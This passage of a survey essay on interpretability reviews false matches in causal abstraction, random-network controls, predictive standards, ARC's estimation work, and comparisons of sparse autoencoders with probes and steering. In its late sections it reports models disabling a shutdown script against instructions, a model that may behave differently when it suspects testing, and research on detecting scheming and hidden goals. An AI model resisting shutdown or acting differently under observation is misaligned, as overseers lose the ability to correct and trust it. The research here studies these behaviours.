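Sutter and colleagues trained such maps in practice, using the indirect-object task from the GPT-2 study and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. A complex map reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues said they could not formally justify that intuition.

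The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. Researchers can therefore catch at least some of these false matches by testing on material that differs from the training data.

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about what it means for an object to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any object does so under a loose enough definition. Searle gave the example of the wall behind him running a word processor. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the result on alignment maps alongside these arguments. Many had hoped to block the arguments by requiring the object to respond correctly to interventions. The copying test includes such a requirement, but a powerful enough map can still pass it.

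Limiting the map to linear functions helps, but false matches are still possible. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, made up a rule that sentences about men take singular verbs and sentences about women take plural ones. A language model has one direction that separates men from women and another that makes the next verb singular or plural, and a linear map can join the two into a single feature. Copying that feature from a sentence about a woman then makes a plural verb more likely, as if the model followed the made-up rule.

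The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a search for this carried 1, and rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly more flexible linear map appeared to succeed. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the simpler explanation is that the model adds without using this feature. The ablation checked whether the model needs those dimensions, which the copying test did not do.

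### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also apply a method to a network with random weights. If the results look as convincing as those from a trained network, the method gives poor evidence about what training produced. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this control on saliency maps, the highlighted images that Hendrycks and Hiscott later criticised.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

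The random networks had no learned concepts, but their input was ordinary text. A random network usually turns the same word into similar activations, so a dictionary can have an easily described entry for that word. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, and the scores fell to about chance.

Some results do show a difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found clearly better scores for a trained one-layer model than for a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smaller models. In a 2024 study of models that play chess, Karvonen and colleagues extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues replied that text differs from chess because most words are rare and each already has a meaning.

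They also found that the variety of tokens an entry responds to does separate trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while most entries in the random models kept responding to one token or a few. The dictionaries may even have described the random networks correctly, since those networks do little more than preserve which word came in. If so, the mistake would be to treat a high score as a sign of learned concepts.

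The reverse control, which Chanin cited, uses a trained model and a partly random dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that such dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Two runs could therefore agree closely on the common features while both missing most of the rest.

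### What recurs across models

Some findings reappear in networks that different people trained separately. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found curve-detecting neurons in several image networks and suggested that similar features and circuits form in many models.

The best example in language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", such a head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time it reads "Mrs". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads in transformers of many sizes. The heads formed during a short period of training in which the models also became much better at using earlier text. Researchers can recognise an induction head by testing it on repeated random tokens, so they don't have to agree on a dictionary of features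 first.

Individual neurons recur less often. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs in all of them. Many of these neurons had clear interpretations. Sets of features may have more in common. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by dictionary features are similar even in different language models. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that a space can recur even when its individual directions don't.

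Different methods also sometimes agree on the same model. For example, many late-layer transcoder features matched single neurons. Such agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one method, because both runs share the same assumptions.

Deliberate replication is still unusual. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that isn't a transformer. The researchers registered their main predictions before running the experiments, then repeated 102 of the conditions on a second collection of text. One result, about how the model handles line breaks, held only for the first collection, so they reclassified it. They also concluded that the circuit they found is not the only one. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tries to make such checks routine. It assigned AI agents to replicate ten well-known interpretability results and graded research on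 whether it was coherent, reproducible and general.

### When two descriptions can both be right

Other sciences also have more than one correct description of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations use different basic quantities, but physicists can convert one into the other and get the same predictions, so they don't have to decide which is correct. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend presenting the features of a sparse autoencoder as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the model's true features.

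Two dictionaries that divide the same space along different directions could be related in this way, and a researcher could show it by converting one into the other. The two algorithms for XOR are a different case, because they produce the same output for every input through different intermediate steps. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the output, but it does matter for editing the network, because changing a particular neuron would have a different effect under each algorithm.

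It therefore makes sense to require agreement on the claims that people intend to use, and to look for cases where the explanations make different predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a hypothetical translation model whose training text contains only male doctors. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word for a doctor. It could represent "doctor", in which case the model may be biased, or it could represent "male". Both explanations fit every sentence in the training text, so telling them apart requires a different kind of sentence, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

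The same applies to the text used to train a dictionary. *Rigorous Interpretation* also describes a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues, in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-style text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Two teams could each describe the model accurately on their own text and still disagree about whether it has such a feature.

Claims that something is absent need the most agreement between analyses. If an auditor finds no feature for deception in one dictionary, a dictionary trained with another seed might still contain one. Only one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, for example, had the entry for Supreme Court citations. Training several dictionaries reduces this risk, but Paulo and Belrose found that each new seed lowered the share of entries unique to one dictionary by a smaller amount, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

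## Can interpretability predict what a model will do?

Researchers can choose between rival explanations of a model by comparing their predictions. Anyone with the weights can already predict a single output by running the model. An explanation adds something if using it takes less work than running the model, or if it covers more inputs than anyone could list and try.

People use the word "prediction" for four different things in this field, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

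- how active a part of the model will be on new text
- what will happen to the output if someone changes that part
- how the unmodified model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried
- which failures will occur that nobody has yet seen

### Predicting activations from a label

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI scored how well a short label predicts a neuron's activations, which is the weakest kind of prediction. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a label for it. Then, given only the label, GPT-4 guessed the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was essentially the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the label was no help.

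Suppose a neuron's real activations are 9 on "Denver", 8 on "Utah", and 0 on "bread" and "violin". With the label "Colorado", the simulator might predict 10, 0, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.64. With the label "Rocky Mountain states", it might predict 10, 10, 0 and 0, for a score of nearly 1. A label that is too narrow therefore scores lower, as long as the test includes text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label.

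Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 had a label that scored at least 0.8. A low score could mean that the neuron does several things, that the label was bad, or that the simulator used a good label poorly. To get better labels, the research organisation Transluce trained a model to write them in 2024, generated several for each neuron, and kept the one that scored best. It labelled every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B this way. Tigges and colleagues later made the test harder to pass by putting the simulated activations back into the model.

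A good score shows that a label predicts a neuron's activity, but it doesn't show that anyone can use the label to predict the model's behaviour. Heap and colleagues' random networks had no useful behaviour to predict, yet they could score as well as trained networks.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A Transluce demonstration used such labels to correct a model that had said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, some of the most active neurons, especially on the word "bigger", had labels about the 9/11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the demonstrators suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about the chances of controlling advanced AI, strongly praised the demonstration.

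The labels suggested a change that might not have worked, so this counts as a successful prediction. But it is a single case, and people already knew about the mistake. A harder test would apply the explanation to other numbers. For example, 9.47 could be a Bible verse but not a date, so if the explanation is right, suppressing only the date neurons should do little to help a model that wrongly ranks 9.47 above 9.9.

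Interventions are often less predictable than this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, the May 2026 paper on scientific standards, describes three common problems. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

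One response is to make prediction the goal of training. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require them to learn something about a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions. The assistants' success would be easy to measure. But an assistant that predicts well could be as hard to understand as the network it studies. People might then know what a change to the network will do without knowing why.

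### Forecasting errors from a circuit

The 2022 study of how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John tested a prediction based on its proposed circuit. The circuit copies the name that isn't repeated, so the model should make more errors if both names appear twice. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one about 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% before. Adding a sentence that mentioned John again did not increase the errors, so the added length did not cause them.

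The researchers could use the circuit to predict which change would cause errors, but not how many. GPT-2 still preferred the right name in about 77% of the altered sentences. The researchers also didn't compare their prediction with one from someone who had seen only the model's outputs, and that person might also have thought of repeating a name.

A stronger design is to explain one network and then check the explanation on others. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They studied one closely. Its single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4.

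The same description held across all 151 networks, so it passed 150 tests beyond the first network. Most circuits get far fewer, though this task was easy and the networks had only one layer. The description also implied that the order of the four numbers shouldn't matter, so the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Average accuracy barely changed, going from 99.92% to 99.93%.

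Researchers have compared forecasts of rare outputs made from a model's internals with forecasts made from its behaviour alone. A failure that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million random samples, so sampling can show only that it is rare. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, reports that methods with access to the internals beat naive sampling in transformers with one to four layers. These methods estimate a probability without requiring a person to understand the mechanism behind it.

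### Proving a minimum accuracy

Gross and colleagues also turned their explanation into compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy and which Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate highly. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, but a proof that uses the explanation can skip most of them.

For the input 12, 5, 40, 7, the proof uses simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 7, and contain at most one other number from the original, 12 or 5. Because of how attention works in these networks, a network that is right on all the simpler inputs must also be right on the original. This reduces the check from combinations of four numbers to combinations of three.

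The shortest proofs save more computation by treating all the numbers far below the largest together and assuming the worst about them. They can do this because those numbers receive very little attention. But if the worst case would lead to a wrong answer, the proof has to count every input that case covers as an error.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
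| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are right 99.9% of the time whichever proof someone uses. The lower figures show how much accuracy a shorter proof can guarantee.

The trick in the last row helps when the worst cases for different parts of a network can't occur together. Suppose one part adds 10 to the correct answer's score on even numbers and subtracts 10 on odd numbers, while another part does the reverse. Their combined contribution is always zero, but a proof that treats them separately has to allow for −10 from each, or −20 in total. The trick accounts for some of what the two parts have in common, which doubled the accuracy proved for about the same amount of computation.

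The proofs also measure how faithful an explanation is. Gross and colleagues approximated each network's attention pattern with a very simple one. In networks where the approximation was closer to the actual pattern, proofs of the same length usually guaranteed a higher accuracy. A researcher with a vague or wrong explanation can't hide it by averaging over a test set, because a proof has to cover every input.

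However, this strictness makes the method hard to scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so its estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee was worthless. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, proofs about large models would either be enormously long or guarantee almost nothing.

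A proof also needs a mathematical definition of the inputs and of success, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "does not deceive the user."

### Competing with sampling

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, is trying to produce such estimates for neural networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* judges a method by whether it can use a network's weights to estimate its average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs would, with the same amount of computation.

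Sampling is a demanding rival. If someone averages the outputs of 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the outputs. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs, and the typical error is 1% of the outputs' standard deviation. This works however complicated the network is. ARC conjectures that for every network there is an explanation, not much longer than the weights, that lets an algorithm do at least as well:

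(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance, in the time of about 1/ε² runs

ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The version here has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The full version therefore gives the algorithm a random question about the network and requires a small average error over the possible questions.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not defined formally. The main rule is that it must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no better explanation would adjust its estimate only for the hundred inputs it has checked, which are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so its estimate would stay close to 0.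 That estimate would be wrong if the network really does always output 1, but ARC argues that in that case there should be a short explanation of why, which the algorithm could use.

The rule is meant for a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. A sampler would take the tests as representative and pass the model. Understanding the structure can also make rare failures much easier to estimate. Suppose a disaster needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so a sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about 3 million runs.

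ARC's explanations do not have to make sense to people. They could be as long as the network and just as hard to read, provided an algorithm can use them.

### Random networks and very small trained ones

The best result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary layered networks with random weights. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. We can calculate this without running any examples, while an estimate from averaging 100 random examples would typically be off by about 0.06.

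Wu and colleagues repeat this kind of calculation layer by layer. They track statistics called cumulants: each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together, and, when they have enough compute, more complicated measures of how the activations depart from a bell curve.

They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling if the permitted error is small enough. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial to their input. In experiments with the more common ReLU neurons, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. It often took longer to run, though, because nobody had optimised it for the hardware.

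The advantage was even greater for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples. If N were a million, the event would have a one in 100 million chance of occurring, and a million samples would have a 99% chance of missing it.

Training breaks the assumptions behind this method. It can make particular departures from the bell curve very important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, which is to handle the changes that training makes, to be much harder.

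ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard trained networks are to understand, even when they are tiny. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as identifying the second-largest number in a list.

| Size of the trained network | Accuracy | How well ARC could predict it from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weights, lists of 2 numbers | Nearly 100% | Predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, with a handful of operations |
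| 32 weights, lists of 3 numbers | 98.5% | Roughly as well as sampling with the same computation |
| 432 weights, lists of 10 numbers | 95.3% | Not as well as sampling |

The researchers calculated the smallest network's error rate from its weights. Measuring it as precisely would have taken tens of thousands of random inputs. People would like to be able to make this kind of prediction for a chatbot.

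The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, and ARC found approximate formulas for five of them. One of the five tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. The researchers then used the same idea to build a larger network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy, better than the trained one. Their formulas were far more precise than a label such as "Colorado", but they still could not estimate the trained network's accuracy, because they had not explained most of its other neurons and the small errors in their approximations mattered more and more.

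ARC's next problem is to find and use the structure that training creates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and says that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". In some cases, the structure may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading them would be useless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record the structure as it forms.

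Critics have doubted that the agenda can work at all. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argued in 2025 that explaining anything interesting requires solving "capacity allocation", roughly the problem of choosing which details to include in an explanation of limited size, and that nobody knows how to do this. According to a later reply, ARC's plan has since become more concrete and no longer seems to require solving that problem. The new plan uses a series of estimators with increasingly large compute budgets. This removes one objection in theory, but nobody has yet shown that the plan works on an interesting trained network.

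### How much prediction is enough?

*Rigorous Interpretation* asks for three things. A claim about a model should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism again across runs and small changes to the input. And it should be predictive, so that researchers can use it to find weaknesses before they appear. The paper judges four families of methods by these standards:

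| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on them | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show which words a model attends to | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the families gets a clear "yes" for prediction. The ratings are the researchers' judgements of whole families, not scores from a test, so a careful study could do better than its family's row in the table. For instance, the explanation of the 151 small transformers was falsifiable, held up in new networks and made correct predictions.

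The paper adds that even if nobody had ever noticed gender bias in translation models, a researcher might find that a model's features for professions and for gender are entangled, and write test sentences about female doctors. For this to count as a prediction, the researcher would have to say in advance which measurement of the features should accompany which errors.

Knowing what a model could have learned isn't enough to predict what it will do. Some popular datasets for testing whether one sentence follows from another contained clues that let a model guess the answer from one sentence alone. According to *Rigorous Interpretation*, Srikanth and Rudinger found in 2022 that models trained on these datasets did not necessarily rely on the clues when they could see both sentences.

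Interpretability researchers have more often explained surprises than predicted them. For example, they noticed that a small network can suddenly start to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training data, which is called grokking, and only later worked out the mechanism. Explanations after the fact can still be useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months, including investigations into why a model misbehaved. But investigators can more easily find an explanation that fits when they already know what happened, which is why Lakatos gave more weight to new predictions.

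Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, sets a much higher standard in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He gives the example of generating random mathematics problems and asking GPT-5.6 to solve them. It is easy to measure how often the model succeeds, but nobody can derive that rate from how it works. Christiano argues that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind in mathematics and physics. If they could do the same for a language model, they might be able to predict when it will stop telling the truth, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

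One objection is that the only way to find out what some computations do is to run them. ARC's standard partly allows for this. Suppose a network reads 100 bits but only the first 10 matter, and its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those bits follow no pattern. An explanation can show that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but someone still has to try all 1,024 combinations. ARC therefore expects only to match sampling in general, and to beat it when there is structure to find.

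Interpretability also doesn't have to meet Christiano's standard for every use. A developer who wants an alarm for one known behaviour only needs to predict when a particular signal will be active. Someone who wants to repair a model needs to predict the effects of a change. The standard matters most when a developer has to decide whether a powerful model will behave well in situations that no test has covered. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

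## Does it beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

A developer who wants an alarm for harmful requests can judge an interpretability method by whether it catches more of them than the baseline does, without deciding what makes a good explanation. People had been asking for such comparisons for some time. In the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, held soon after *Towards Monosemanticity*, a sceptic was happy for the field to support methods that weren't competitive yet, as long as somebody eventually compared them with the alternatives. Researchers published three large comparisons in 2025, and sparse autoencoders did badly in all of them.

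### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the chat model Gemma 2 9B to test whether features help detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. They expected features to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe restricted to a few features, such as "danger" or "violence", is less able to do this.

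The training data combined harmful prompts from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used different collections, two jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data, and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a request in capital letters.

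On this test the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe with a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

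Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had thrown away useful information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the loss. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may not build "harmful intent" out of a few simple concepts, or that the dictionary may represent accidental differences just as well as real ones.

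The features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers cleaned up this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too, so the final scores understate what the autoencoder contributed.

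A linear probe also reads a model's activations, so this result is evidence against sparse autoencoders but not against looking inside models. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probe worked given how little compute it needs, and they expect developers to find many uses for such probes in monitoring.

### The same contest on 113 datasets

Harmful intent could have been an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. They simulated a practitioner who tries five standard methods on validation data and uses the best one. They then added probes built on sparse autoencoder features to the options and checked whether the test score improved. Choosing the method on validation data prevents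 anyone from picking the winner after seeing the test results.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have dropped slightly. The researchers had expected features to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they created four:

| Condition | How the researchers created it | Effect of using features |
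|---|---|---|
| Little data | As few as 2 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples belong to one class | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | No meaningful improvement |
| Changed inputs | Eight test sets with, for example, translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | Often worse than an ordinary linear probe |

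One of the tasks with changed inputs was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. They looked at the feature and found that it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. It is harder to find out why a linear probe has failed, so features have an advantage that the scores don't reflect.

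Some earlier studies had found that features did better than raw activations. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that features were slightly better for detecting prompts about the misuse of biology. They recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes use only the last token. For a fair comparison, they did the same with the raw activations. But this made for a weak baseline, because a single number in the raw activations usually has no clear meaning and its highest value isn't very informative.

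Kantamneni and colleagues found that feature-based probes beat baseline probes on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6% when the feature-based probes could use the whole prompt. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baseline a better way to use the whole prompt, by training it to decide which tokens to pay attention to. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly misled at first by promising results for sparse autoencoders, and that the improvements disappeared once they had worked hard on a baseline.

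They also tested eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. The newer ones did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though researchers had steadily improved reconstruction over those years.

Work from 2026 has not reversed these results. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a new training objective, but in a matched pair of autoencoders it brought no gain over the usual objective on 113 probing tasks. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found a similar gap outside language. A linear probe could predict errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single autoencoder feature passed the researchers' checks for that task. They point out that the probe was trained on labels and could use all 256 activation values, while the autoencoder had no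 labels.

Researchers now have a better idea of why studies disagree. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, compares several studies that reached different verdicts on feature-based probes. It concludes that the studies need not contradict one another, because they used different tokens, features, classifiers and baselines. A claim that features "work for classification" therefore means little without the name of the method they beat.

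### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for steering as well as detection. It uses sets of 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features for two Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, a method has to make the model bring a concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model then gives the answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

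The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the others scores 3 ÷ (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. A model that is asked for a soup recipe and writes a fluent essay on the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score zero, however strongly the researchers had steered it towards the bridge.

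Asking the model to include a concept worked best for getting the concept into its output, and fine-tuning came second. One of the best methods for detecting concepts simply subtracts the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the labels of their own features.

But those labels may have been part of the problem. Suppose a feature is labelled "baseball" but makes the model write about sports injuries. Steering with it would score badly on baseball, even if it controlled sports injuries perfectly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active throughout posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere.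 They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas they say AxBench had used one strength for all.

Steering with these features scored nearly as well on AxBench as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their original labels, they got roughly the same poor results as Wu and colleagues. Better labelling and selection therefore seem to improve steering.

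However, the comparison with LoRA is less fair than it looks. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new ones appear to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA might have improved too if the researchers had rerun it. Their method also picks concepts for which a good feature exists, while a developer usually starts with a concept that the dictionary may not contain. Prompting still did better than steering on the new concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a kind of "*controlled* damage" to the model. They think it is mainly useful in research, for checking that a label describes what a feature does and not just the text that activates it.

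Later scores are hard to add to this ranking. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) used AxBench's concepts to show that a method called a shift adapter steers about as well as LoRA. Its results can be compared with each other but not with AxBench's published ones, because it scored shorter answers to different instructions.

Prompting has a built-in advantage over steering because developers train chat models to follow prompts. Steering is more useful when prompting doesn't work. For example, a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe an assurance in the prompt that it isn't. Anthropic used steering to fix this problem in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda and colleagues could not think of any method they expected to work better. Even there, sparse autoencoder features did not beat a simple steering direction.

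### Proxy tasks and the simplest method first

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues explained how they now choose and judge projects. They changed their approach partly because models had become capable enough to show behaviour that people could previously only speculate about. Most existing interpretability techniques struggled with this behaviour because it involves large models, long chains of reasoning and complicated environments. The researchers were also disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability research, including their own.

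The researchers' main example was sparse autoencoders, which they had hoped could turn any activation into something a person can read. They learned little from lower reconstruction error about whether this was realistic. The study of harmful intent was more informative because it tested, and disproved, the specific prediction that feature-based probes would cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

A project under the new approach starts with what the team calls a North Star, a long-term goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming (secretly working towards its own goals). The researchers then pick a proxy task, such as discovering a goal that another team has hidden in a model. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if these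 fail.

People can also explore without a task in mind, but only for a limited time, which the team aims to keep to about two weeks. After that, they should look for a task on which their discovery helps, even if they have to choose the task to suit the discovery. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once. The team also describes a less strict approach used by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The team considers that group unusually successful, but credits this partly to good research taste and doesn't recommend the same freedom to most people.

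A case of apparent resistance to shutdown shows why the team tries simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled a script to prevent the shutdown, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation.

The researchers first read the model's reasoning. The model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

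The explanation may not hold for other models. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda and colleagues could not investigate because they had no access to those models' internals. They guessed that a model trained for programming might treat a shutdown script as a puzzle to solve.

### Discovering the unexpected

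The DeepMind team still uses sparse autoencoders to find things nobody was looking for. Its examples include finding features that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question, and extracting a hidden goal. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that sparse autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on concepts people already have in mind but are powerful for discovering new ones. They say this difference explains why some studies of sparse autoencoders have positive results and others negative ones.

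The rule fits the experiment on harmful intent well. The researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, and a linear probe detected it better. Nobody had thought about question marks until a feature revealed them.

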